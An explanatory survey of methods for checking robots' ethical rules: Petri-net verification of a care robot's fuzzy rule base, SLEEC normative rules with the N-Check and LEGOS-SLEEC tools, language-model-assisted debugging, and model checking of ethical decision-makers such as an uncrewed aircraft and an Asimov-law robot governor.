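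In an ordinary Petri net, firing a transition uses up its input tokens. Facts should not be used up this way, because a patient's illness is still severe after a rule has used that fact. *New approach to verify rule-based systems using Petri nets* (He, Chu and Yang, 1999) therefore uses ω-nets. *Using Petri nets to verify acyclic rule-based system* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2008) explains that ω behaves like infinity. Subtracting a token from ω leaves ω, so the fact remains available to other rules. Dyoub and Lisi write 1 for a place that holds a token and 0 for one that does not.

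The list of ones and zeros, called a marking, records everything the robot has concluded so far. Its digits are grouped by severity, mental condition, risk and action, so the marking for a patient with low severity and a good mental condition is 100 100 000 000. Only one rule can fire, and it adds low risk, which changes the marking to 100 100 100 000. Another rule can then fire, and it adds "accept the refusal", which changes the marking to 100 100 100 100. The run ends there because no rule can add anything new.

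The reachability graph is a map of such runs. Each node is a marking, and each arrow connects it to the marking that results when rules fire. Each fault has its own sign in the graph:

- Incompleteness: a place or transition never appears.
- Inconsistency: two values of the same property, such as low risk and high risk, hold tokens at once.
- Circularity: the graph contains a loop, because firing a rule leads back to an earlier marking.
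- Redundancy: the algorithm has underlined a transition as superfluous.

Dyoub and Lisi report that the robot's rules are free of incompleteness, circularity and redundancy. They don't say clearly whether the rules are inconsistent, only that two values of one property existing together may indicate inconsistency. The table is good evidence that the rules have none of the four faults. The run they describe is much weaker evidence. It starts from low severity and a good mental condition, and uses only two of the twelve rules and four of the twelve places. A mistake in any of the other ten rules would not have affected it.

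A full check needs a separate run from each of the nine combinations. Tracing these runs by hand shows that each fires exactly one risk rule and then one action rule, and that together they use all twelve rules.

Kouzehgar and colleagues checked their rules about professors in one run, with tokens in all the input places. For the care robot, this would describe a patient whose illness is low, medium and high in severity at the same time. All three actions would get tokens, and the graph would show an inconsistency that isn't in the rules.

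Fuzzy sets complicate this a little, because a patient can be partly a medium case and partly a high one. The rules may then support two levels of risk, each to some degree. This is normal in a fuzzy system, and the robot can blend the two levels into one percentage. It can't blend actions this way, because there is nothing halfway between accepting a refusal and asking again. The system needs some way to choose between them, and the four structural checks don't cover that choice.

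### Deleting a rule and adding a contradictory one

Deliberately damaging the rules can show what a check is able to detect. If the designers had forgotten the rule for medium severity and a bad mental condition, the run for such a patient would start at 010 001 000 000 and stop there, because no rule could fire. The robot would reach no level of risk and take no action. In the table, the missing rule would appear as an empty cell.

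An engineer who looks only for places and transitions that never appear could easily overlook the missing rule, because other rules still use medium severity, use a bad mental condition, or lead to high risk. All twelve places and all eleven surviving rules appear across the remaining runs, so the graph as a whole looks complete. To find the error, the engineer has to check that every starting combination leads to an action.

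In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a review of methods for checking expert systems, Preece found a similar limit in two of Lockheed's tools, which could detect some symptoms of missing knowledge but not missing rules in general.

Some gaps are easier to find. If the designers had left out the rule for medium risk instead, "medium risk" would be a dead end and "ask again later" would never receive a token. The engineer would see both errors when comparing the graph with the list of places.

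Now suppose that all twelve rules are back, and someone adds a thirteenth: if severity is medium and the mental condition is good, risk is high, with a certainty factor of 0.90. The existing rule for this patient concludes that risk is low, with a factor of 0.80. Both fire, and the run goes like this:

| Step | Severity | Mental condition | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 010 | 100 | 000 | 000 |
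| After the risk rules fire | 010 | 100 | 101 | 000 |
| After the action rules fire | 010 | 100 | 101 | 101 |

The robot has concluded that the risk is both low and high, and that it should both accept the refusal and ask again now. The table would show the same fault as a cell with two entries.

Someone who only watched the robot might never notice that its rules contradict each other. If both conditions are fully true, the rules support accepting the refusal to degree 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and asking again now to degree 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. A robot that took the best-supported action would therefore ask again every time.

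After a conflict is found, someone still has to decide which rule to remove. In the rule base about professors, the graph showed two rules with the same conditions, a medium amount of testing and a high amount of homework. The professor's power to attract students was medium in one rule's conclusion and low in the other's. Kouzehgar and colleagues consulted the students and dropped the rule for "low", even though its certainty factor was higher, at 0.75 against 0.65.

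That repair seems to have created a new fault. Another of the ten printed rules concludes that a professor is very popular, and one of its conditions is low attractiveness, which only the deleted rule could establish. The popularity rule now has a dangling antecedent and can never fire. Engineers should therefore rerun the whole check after each correction, however small.

### From expert systems to moral rules

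Structural checking began with expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge in the form of rules. In 1982 Suwa and colleagues published a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic. Preece reports that the checker is generally considered the first of its kind. It listed every combination of conditions in a table, much like the one for the care robot.

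In one example, the dose of a cancer drug depended on three conditions with two possible values each, which gave eight combinations. The checker found two combinations with no rule, a pair of conflicting rules and a pair of redundant ones. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker also suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked.

According to Preece, a checker of this sort called COVER found faults in working systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. Its simplest checks, for problems such as dead ends and missing values, found the largest share.

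Large rule bases can take a lot of computing time to check. One tool, KB-Reducer, took 10 hours to check 570 rules on the machines of its day. COVER saved time by testing only combinations of facts that the existing rules connected. If the designers never thought to connect two facts, COVER may not detect that a rule about them is missing.

Engineers could use reachability graphs to follow long chains of rules. Ding and colleagues give the example of a company deciding whether to keep funding a research project. One rule gives a project low priority if it is likely to run over budget. If the project is also likely to succeed technically, two other rules applied in sequence lead to the same result through a poor return on investment. The graph shows this redundancy, which an engineer comparing rules two at a time could miss.

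Ding and colleagues also criticized the earlier method of He and colleagues because the user must specify in advance which facts to start from and which goals to reach. A poor choice may leave faults undetected. The care robot's single run had this weakness because it started from only one kind of patient.

Researchers then applied the method to human behaviour as well as expert knowledge. Liu, Yang and Shi (2008), in *Verification and validation of fuzzy rules-based human behavior models*, used fuzzy Petri nets to check the rules that govern simulated people in military exercises. Dyoub and Lisi drew on this line of research for their care robot. Rules about what a soldier would do have the same form as rules about what a robot ought to do, so the method transfers easily.

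The ethical application has much less evidence behind it than the expert-system tools. The care robot is a small teaching example, and Dyoub and Lisi were still looking into software that could automate the checks.

### How a cruel rule base can pass

Relabelling the places does not change a reachability graph. Suppose a malicious designer replaces "accept the refusal" with "scold her", "ask again later" with "lock her door" and "ask again now" with "force the pill into her mouth". The net still has twelve places and twelve transitions, connected in the same way. Every run produces the same ones and zeros, so the rule base passes all four tests. It also passes the extra check on risk, because the table has not changed.

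Preece regards this as a fundamental limit of such programs, which work from the form of the rules and have no knowledge of the world. People can supply some of that knowledge. EVA, one of the Lockheed tools, let users declare two facts incompatible, such as being male and being pregnant, and then searched for inputs that would lead to both. A hospital could similarly declare that the robot must never use force on a competent patient, but the hospital would then be checking the rules against a moral standard. In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi separate structural checks from moral ones. They use the Petri net to find structural errors, and compare the robot's decisions with the views of different stakeholders to find moral disagreement.

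Honest mistakes can also get through. The graph records whether a rule fires but not how strongly, so if the designers mistyped a certainty factor of 0.90 as 0.10, the markings would stay the same. The nine combinations are complete only for the two inputs the designers chose, so the robot's rules passed even though they left out the long-term consequences of a missed dose.

The printed rules also mishandle repeated refusals. When the risk is high, the robot asks again immediately. If the patient refuses again and her condition has not changed, the inputs are the same, so the robot keeps asking for as long as she refuses. Unless another part of the robot stops it, a seriously ill patient gets much the same treatment as she would from a robot that asks every minute until she gives in.

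The test for circularity does not detect this loop because each decision ends properly after two steps, and the loop runs through the patient, who is not part of the net. The designers might want to prevent it with a rule such as "ask at most three times in an hour, unless a nurse says otherwise". The robot's rules cannot express that because they include no count of refusals, no clock and no provision for exceptions.

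## Checking rules with exceptions, deadlines and conflicting duties

To stop the care robot from pestering a patient who keeps refusing her pill, its designers need rules with a clock and exceptions. SLEEC, a language for writing such rules, provides both. The name stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", and the intended authors are lawyers, ethicists, doctors and users, most of whom cannot program. In SLEEC, the hospital could write:

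`when PillRefused and riskHigh then AskAgain within 5 minutes unless (refusalsThisHour >= 3) then CallNurse within 5 minutes`

After the third refusal in an hour, the robot calls a nurse instead of asking again.

### How a SLEEC rule works

A SLEEC rule refers to events, such as a refusal, and to measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as the number of refusals so far. Names of events start with a capital letter and names of measures with a small one. Five keywords connect them:

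- "When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, along with any further conditions.
- "Then" introduces the response, which the robot must carry out or, if "not" comes first, must avoid.
- "Within" sets the deadline for a required response or the length of a ban.
- "Unless" introduces an exception, which specialists call a defeater. It cancels the response and may put another in its place.
- "Otherwise" introduces a fallback in case the response misses its deadline.

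These rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions without changing its overall goals, according to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team turns a broad principle into a rule. The team picks an observable proxy for the principle, then finds a robot capability that can observe it. In one example, ALMI, a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments, uses the user's assent as a proxy for her autonomy and detects it through speech recognition.

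The word "unless" needs care. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse a rule for a nursing-home robot that Beverley Townsend and colleagues had written. If the user asks, the robot should open the curtains, unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard and colleagues translate this into three plain conditionals:

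- If she asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain.
- If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

They also argue that "unless" on its own means less than listeners tend to assume. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" requires the robot to open them when the user is dressed, but does not forbid opening them when the user is undressed, although most people would assume it does.

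*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) adapts SLEEC rules to fuzzy sets like the ones in the care robot, which suit conditions that come in degrees, such as "highly distressed". It rejects an earlier reading of "unless" as an inclusive "or", because that reading leads to inconsistencies in rules with several exceptions.

### Five checks on a dressing robot

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method for finding five kinds of fault in a set of SLEEC rules, and illustrates it with a robot that helps people get dressed. Redundancy and conflict also occur in simple if-then rules, but deadlines make both harder to see.

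A rule is redundant if removing it would not allow the robot to do anything new. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks it to. Two other rules require it to signal at once that it will open them, and to do so within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule is then redundant. If the robot had 40 minutes after the signal, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant.

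In a vacuous conflict, triggering a rule always leads to a breach of some rule. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of a request. The robot can obey both rules only if no dressed user ever asks, which it cannot control.

A situational conflict arises only after a particular sequence of events. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must now keep them closed for 30 minutes if a dressed user asks (the second rule is invented for this example). If the robot calls support at 12:00 and the user makes her request at 12:10, the robot must open the curtains by 12:40 but is not allowed to until after 12:40. If she had asked at 12:05, the ban would have ended at 12:35, leaving five minutes to open them. The robot could also have avoided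 the conflict by opening the curtains at 12:01.

Rules are over-restrictive if they make some desired behaviour impossible. The dressing robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its designers want it to stay with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes, it cannot do so without breaking a rule.

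Rules pass this check if they permit at least one course of events that includes the desired behaviour, even if that course is a bad one. For example, if the designers let the robot stay for 25 minutes after calling for help, the rules would pass, but the robot could be with the patient for more than half an hour only by waiting more than five minutes before calling. To let it call at once and still stay that long, the designers would have to allow more than 30 minutes after the call.

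Calinescu and colleagues found a more serious case of over-restriction in ALMI's rules. If a user is lying on the floor, the robot must call emergency support unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could never call for her, which made assent a poor proxy for autonomy here. The repair applied the ban only to responsive users, so the robot needed a way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

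Rules are insufficient if the robot can obey all of them and still do something its designers want to prevent. Feng and colleagues give a privacy example, but the user in their printed version is dressed, so her privacy is not at risk. The fault is real if she is undressed, because the rule "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed" then places no limits on the robot, and it may open the curtains anyway. Feng and colleagues probably meant to forbid this, which requires adding "then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" after the exception.

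### Turning the checks into logic

N-Check treats each check as a satisfiability problem, in which a program called a solver looks for values that make a set of logical statements true together. Here the values describe a possible timeline: which events happen, when they happen, and what the measures are at each moment. The two rules in the vacuous conflict become:

- For every request at a time *t* when the user is dressed, there is an opening at some time *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 30.
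- For every request at a time *t*, there is no opening at any time *u* with *t* ≤ *u* ≤ *t* + 40.

The solver can satisfy both statements with a timeline that contains no requests. N-Check therefore adds a third statement, that a dressed user makes a request. If the request comes at time 0, there must be an opening between 0 and 30 but none between 0 and 40. No timeline can satisfy all three statements, so there is a conflict.

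Three of the other checks differ only in what N-Check adds to the rules and which answer indicates a fault:

| Check | Statements given to the solver | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | All the other rules, plus a breach of this one | No timeline fits |
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, plus the event that triggers this one | No timeline fits |
| Over-restriction | All the rules, plus the desired behaviour | No timeline fits |
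| Insufficiency | All the rules, plus the unwanted behaviour | A timeline fits |

Situational conflicts are harder to express this way. The solver would have to find a past from which every possible future breaks a rule, but an ordinary search finds only one timeline at a time. N-Check looks for a moment when a newly triggered rule requires a response that another duty already blocks. Every situational conflict it finds is real, but it misses some that develop later.

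Suppose the robot must open the curtains 30 to 60 minutes after the user asks, and must start dressing her within 30 minutes if she says she is cold. Once it starts dressing her, it may not open the curtains for an hour. If she makes the request and the complaint at the same moment, no rule blocks either response yet. But whenever the robot starts dressing her within the 30 minutes, the ban will cover the whole period for opening the curtains, so it cannot meet both duties. Feng and colleagues call such conflicts transitive and leave them to future work.

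The tool also uses the solver's output to explain the fault. When no timeline fits, the solver produces a proof in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on. The tool traces these links from the contradiction back to the original rules and displays only the rules used, with the relevant clauses highlighted, so an ethicist does not have to read the proof. For an insufficiency, the tool shows a timeline in which the unwanted behaviour happens although the robot obeys every rule. For a situational conflict, it shows the timeline and the clashing clauses.

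Computing time could become a problem for large rule sets. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, even in a simplified version without deadlines. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and in the worst cases the time can grow exponentially with the size of the rule set.

### Results from nine systems

The rule sets in Feng and colleagues' evaluation were small enough to check quickly. They covered nine systems, including care robots, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a monitor for drivers' attention. There were 233 rules in all, between 15 and 39 per system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers took part in writing them. Each analysis took 20 to 46 seconds on a laptop, and the authors of the rules then judged which of the reported faults were genuine:

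| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in total, but the genuine issues in this breakdown add up to 68. The difference equals the number of false alarms, so someone may have subtracted the false alarms twice.

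The situational conflicts are the best argument for using a tool. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three measures, out of 20 to 33, had particular values. People reading through the rules would struggle to notice such conflicts. The authors had already met to review their rules by hand, which probably explains why no vacuous conflicts remained. They said they would rather have skipped the meeting and used the tool, which would have saved them at least 10 hours.

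Insufficiencies were the most common fault, but the tool can only test for concerns that somebody has written down. The six false alarms came from concerns that were too general. Some concerns needed discussion, such as whether it is bad to let patients disconnect their health sensors. Across all types of fault, the most common repair was adding a rule (60%), followed by refining an existing one (23%).

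The rule writers were co-authors of the study, although the team kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the method. The study had no comparison group working without the tool. It also had no independent list of the faults in these rules, so it is unknown how many N-Check missed.

### Making the tools usable, and adding language models

Early users of LEGOS-SLEEC, the program that carries out N-Check, had practical complaints. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a study with eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher. The program did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so users had to guess what was wrong. The timelines listed the value of every measure at every moment, though only a few mattered. To fix an insufficiency, users had to search the whole rule set for a rule they could tighten. The study produced 233 rules,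 as many as the N-Check evaluation, but Kolyakov and colleagues report only 40 faults, which is another reason to treat the totals as approximate.

They responded by adding an editor that completes and checks the text, and by shortening the diagnoses. When four people tried both versions, the new one reduced the average time to understand and resolve a conflict by about 40%, and an insufficiency by about half. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the diagnoses, because each person used the two versions on different systems and the editor's automatic completion also saved time.

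Another weakness of the checkers is that they ignore what the names of events mean. Suppose that when a robot's battery is low, one rule requires it to mute notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person can see the conflict, but the solver treats "MuteNotifications" and "SendUserWarning" as unrelated symbols. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 suggest such hidden relations between events or between measures. A program removes suggestions that contradict each other, and the people who wrote the rules confirm or reject the rest before the solver uses them. They need to review the suggestions carefully because in early trials the model tended to suggest relations that did not exist.

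Language models can also explain conflicts and propose repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a test in which two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair rule sets with planted errors, with 25 minutes per task. Both groups resolved all four problems with the model's help, but only two of four without it. They used the model first, so practice does not explain the difference. Some of the model's suggestions had faulty syntax.

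The experiment measured whether the repaired rules were free of conflict but not whether they were morally better, and a repair can achieve the first without the second. In one of Kleijwegt and colleagues' examples, one rule requires a robot to call emergency support for a fallen user, and another forbids the call if the emergency level is low. Deleting either rule resolves the conflict, but choosing which one to delete is a moral decision. An expert who is short of time may accept a model's suggestion because it makes the warning disappear.

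### Is a conflict between duties a fault?

Some conflicts may not come from mistakes in the rules. Suppose a care home requires its robot to stay with any resident who has fallen, and two residents fall at the same moment in different rooms. The rule is a good one, but the robot now has a duty to stay with both residents and cannot do so. If the designers weaken the rule until the checker finds no conflict, the rules will be consistent but will describe less accurately what the residents are owed.

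The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made a similar point about human morality in 1980. She argued that moral rules are consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them. By that standard, situational conflicts don't make rules inconsistent, because in some possible worlds the events that cause them never coincide. Marcus concluded that people should try to arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas don't arise, as the care home could do by buying a second robot.

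The best defence of checking for conflicts is that the robot will do something even when its rules don't settle what it should do. Its behaviour may then depend on an accidental detail of its programming, such as which rule the software reads first. This is a fault in the robot's instructions even if the moral dilemma is real, and designers can accept the dilemma while still deciding in advance what the robot should do.

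One way to resolve a conflict between duties is to rank them. ALMI must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but if a user has fallen and refuses help, it must not call for four minutes. These rules conflict if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes of the ban, because the call is due before the ban ends. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but it also reduces the protection for everyone who falls and refuses help when there is no fire. The robot could keep the four-minute ban if the smoke alarm took priority over the refusal, an approach they also describe for its runtime controls. Ranking duties cannot help with the two fallen residents, though, because the robot has the same duty to each.

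Designers can also write an exception into a rule, as long as everyone reads it the same way. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give a rule for DAISY, a system that helps to assess patients in emergency departments. DAISY must not examine patients of a certain religion, unless the patient directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. Suppose there is an emergency and the patient has given no directions. In the SLEEC tools, the last exception that applies takes precedence, so the ban is lifted. In the main translation that Troquard and colleagues use, the second exception matters only if the first applies, so the ban remains. They mention the other reading as an alternative. A doctor who approved the English rule would probably not expect DAISY to keep the ban in an emergency.

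A fallback duty, introduced by "otherwise", preserves more of the original obligation. The care home could require the robot to stay with a fallen resident or, failing that, to send a member of staff. N-Check then reports a conflict only if something also blocks the fallback. But under the formal definition of "otherwise", a robot that misses the first duty satisfies the rule by performing the second, whatever its reason for missing the first. A robot that never stayed with anyone and always sent staff would comply. The designers would need a further rule about when the fallback is acceptable.

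The last option is to change to a logic that allows conflicting duties. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, does not allow an agent to have a duty both to do something and not to do it, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give an example in which one rule requires B after A, another forbids B after A, and a third requires C after A. The checker will flag the third rule as redundant, because once A happens, one of the first two rules must be broken, so nobody can break the third rule alone. The researchers therefore advise resolving conflicts before looking for redundancies.

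Some deontic logics tolerate conflict by dropping the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The robot then ought to stay with the first resident and ought to stay with the second, but it has no duty to be in two rooms at once, and its other duties are unaffected. Troquard and colleagues' translation has a similar effect, perhaps unintentionally. It uses separate symbols for "obliged to open the curtains" and "obliged not to open them", so a robot could have both obligations without formal contradiction. Tolerating conflict makes it possible to record the duty that the robot failed to fulfil, which may call for an apology or an explanation, but it does not help the robot choose between the two residents.

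A checker's report looks the same whether the cause is a mistyped deadline or a choice in which every option violates a duty, so people have to work out which it is. Calinescu and colleagues list resolving value conflicts as an open problem and call for methods to help stakeholders agree on which values come first. If the stakeholders cannot agree, the project may have to be cancelled, which Calinescu and colleagues consider better than deploying a robot that might violate people's norms.

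## Proving that the system follows its own rules

Even if everyone at the hospital approves the care robot's rules, its program may not follow them. Staff can try the program on a few imaginary patients, but engineers can sometimes prove that it never breaks a particular rule. They call this formal verification, because they state the rule in a formal logic and work from an exact description of the program.

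### How model checking works

The usual method is model checking. Take the care robot's rule against asking again after a third refusal in an hour.

Engineers first model the decision-maker as a set of possible states and the steps between them. Here a state could include the risk to the patient, how many times she has refused this hour, and the count stored in the robot's memory. Each time the robot asks her to take the pill, the model branches because she may accept or refuse.

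They then write the rule as a logical property. Linear temporal logic is a common choice because it adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic:

`always (refusals ≥ 3 → not AskAgain)`

The model checker follows every branch. When a run ends or reaches a state that the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last branching point and tries another branch. If no run breaks the property, the property holds for the model. If one does, the checker reports that run as a counterexample.

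Suppose the programmer made a small mistake, so that the robot decides what to do before adding the latest refusal to its count. The checker would find this run for a patient at high risk:

| Event | Actual refusals | Count the robot uses | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 1 | 0 | Ask again |
| Second refusal | 2 | 1 | Ask again |
| Third refusal | 3 | 2 | Ask again |

The last response breaks the rule. A tester who had the patient refuse only once or twice would have missed the error.

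Writing a separate model takes work and can introduce mistakes. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that some tools avoid this by running the actual program through all its possible executions. They used AJPF, which does this for "agent" programs. These programs store beliefs and goals explicitly and choose actions by rules. A belief here is a piece of stored information, which may be false.

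In the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) describes giving the decision-maker every possible combination of beliefs, so that engineers do not need to model the whole world around it. A vehicle with two possible beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a clear path, has four combinations, because it can hold both, either one or neither. The engineers can then prove that whenever the vehicle believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop.

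### Two kinds of property

Ideally, engineers would prove that a system always does the right thing. Dennis and Fisher consider this difficult or even impossible to formalize, so they prove two narrower kinds of property. The first is that the program implements its ethical reasoning correctly, for example that it always picks the option its theory ranks as least unethical. The second is that the designers chose the right rules, which is tested by checking the system's choices in specific scenarios. They liken the first to verification and the second to validation.

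*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an uncrewed aircraft with an ethical policy, a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one. Several principles can share a rank. The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air and consults the policy only when its ordinary plans have run out. A planner then proposes new plans, each labelled with the principles it might violate. The aircraft compares two plans rank by rank, starting with the most serious violations, and chooses the one with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ.

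In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. In the text's ranking, damage to the aircraft itself is the least serious violation and a collision with a manned aircraft is the most serious, so the aircraft turns left.

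But the program code printed beside this scenario ranks the four principles in the opposite order. An aircraft using that order would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a mistake in the printed extract, since Dennis and colleagues report that their aircraft turned left. But if the working program had contained the same mistake, a proof that it always picked the least unethical plan according to its policy would still have succeeded. Someone would have had to check the scenario itself to find the mistake.

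The proofs in the 2013 study concerned a different scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and any evasive manoeuvre may fail. The checker showed that whenever the aircraft chose a plan that violated a principle, every other untried plan violated a principle at least as serious. The model had only 54 states, and each proof took less than half a minute.

### The emergency landing

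The case of the aircraft that must make an emergency landing is a small example of checking the rules themselves. Its policy has four principles, from the most to the least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself and do not damage property. Dennis and Fisher give it four possible landing sites:

| Landing site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
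| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

Each site may or may not be available, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Leaving out the one with nowhere to land, there are 15 sets of options to check. The property is:

`always (land on road → empty field not available)`

This case is small enough to check by hand. The empty field is available in eight of the 15 sets, and the aircraft lands there every time. Of the other seven sets, one contains only the field with people, so the aircraft has to land there. Four contain either the power lines or the road but not both, and in these the aircraft avoids the field with people if it is an option. The last two contain both the road and the power lines, which tie because each puts only property at risk.

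The 2013 version breaks this tie with more detailed principles. In that version, landing in the field with power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground and damaging the aircraft, so the aircraft prefers the road. It lands on the road in four of the 15 sets, and the property holds because none of those four includes the empty field.

This is a weaker test of the policy than it looks, though. The empty field violates no principle, so it ranks above the road whatever order the designers give the principles. The system would still pass if they had mistakenly ranked property above people.

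A better test of the ranking is whether the aircraft lands among people only if no other site is available. With the mistaken ranking, the checker would find a counterexample in which the aircraft lands in the field with people even though the road is available. Dennis and Fisher imply that they checked preferences besides the one about the road, but do not list them.

These checks cover only the plans written into the scenario. Dennis's slides describe a more general search that used anonymous plans and tried every combination of violated principles. It showed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. Checking the named landing sites gives evidence about the policy, and the general search adds evidence about the program.

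### A robot governed by Asimov's laws

The aircraft was hypothetical, but a 2019 study by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, applied the method to working robots. They say their robot controller was the first with formally verified ethical reasoning.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics served as a test code of ethics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two laws.

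The robot's ordinary controller suggests tasks, such as walking to an object. A simulator predicts where the robot and a nearby human would end up after each task. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more tasks in which the robot walks into the human's path. In the experiments, a second robot played the human.

A separate component, the governor, then compares the tasks two at a time. It compares them first on danger to the human, then on how close the robot gets to where the human ordered it to go, and finally on danger to the robot. If two tasks are both good enough on one measure, they count as equal on it. If they are equal on all three, the governor compares walking distances or waiting times.

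Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each law. In simplified notation, where `better1(A, B)` means that task A is better than task B by the first law, the properties are:

- `always (chosen(A) → not better1(B, A))`
- `always (chosen(A) and better2(B, A) → better1(A, B))`
- `always (chosen(A) and better3(B, A) → better1(A, B) or better2(A, B))`

The last of these means that the robot chooses a task more dangerous to itself only when the alternative is worse for the human or for obeying the order.

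This notation follows Bremner and colleagues' prose explanation. Their printed formulas use the comparison sign inconsistently, and however one reads it, at least one formula would fail for a correct governor. The proofs succeeded, so the formulas in the tool were presumably different from the printed ones. A model checker checks only the formula it receives, so somebody has to compare each formula with the law it is supposed to express.

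The checker had to consider every way that the tasks might compare. For two tasks, each law has three possible results: one task is better, the other is better, or they are equal. Three laws give 3³ = 27 combinations, before counting the tie-breakers. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. The search grew accordingly:

| Tasks | Comparisons allowed | States | Time for each property |
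|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| Three | All | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Only consistent ones | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

The "consistent" comparisons exclude circles, in which task A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. When the team tried to prove that the governor always chooses a task, the checker quickly found a circle as a counterexample. No task in a circle is best, so the governor chooses nothing.

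Ruling out circular comparisons is reasonable because the comparisons come from measured distances, which cannot produce circular ones. But it means the three-task proofs do not cover every possible set of comparisons, as Dennis and Fisher's later summary suggests.

The proofs may also cover fewer tasks than the robot considers. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner adds three, but in their experiments the governor compared five, the planner's three and the controller's original two. The results probably extend to five tasks, because the governor compares tasks in pairs, but the model checking did not cover five.

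Nobody validated Asimov's laws themselves. In one experiment, a human ordered a robot to walk to a dangerous object and it obeyed, as the second law requires. A hospital might not want a robot that obeys a confused patient's order to damage itself. The laws also give no guidance when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

The proofs also take the definition of danger as given. In most of the experiments, the robot counted anything within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object as too close. Bremner and colleagues note that raising this limit for the robot's own safety could make it more inclined to protect itself. All three properties would still hold, because they depend only on how the tasks compare under the chosen limit.

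### Other ethical theories

The governor was a convenient case because Asimov's laws rank the options, whereas other theories only divide them into permissible and impermissible. HERA, a system from 2017, uses a causal model to evaluate a robot's actions under ethical theories. Juno, a new version of HERA from 2021, is built in the same software framework as AJPF, so engineers can apply model checking to it.

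Under the principle of double effect, Juno has no "least bad" option to look for. An engineer could try to prove that the program never chooses a plan that breaks one of the principle's conditions, but that property would largely restate the program. Proving what the program does in specific scenarios is more informative. Dennis and Fisher tried to prove that their smart home always evacuates during a fire, whatever the time of day, but the property fails for the home that refused to turn on its lights.

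Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), instead use a model based on duties, which labels actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They apply it to an uncrewed aircraft taxiing towards take-off. Their model checker took less than an eighth of a second per query, even with 40 obstacles on the airfield.

This example involves little ethics, because an "ethical" route is one without obstacles. Answering the checker's questions is also easier than proving good behaviour. Five of the six are about whether at least one run has a certain feature, such as ending in take-off. The only one about all runs is whether the aircraft ever travels 250 feet. None tests whether the aircraft avoids forbidden actions, because the method removes steps that involve them before the checker starts. The results show that the checks are fast, but the aircraft's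 good behaviour depends on someone having labelled the actions correctly.

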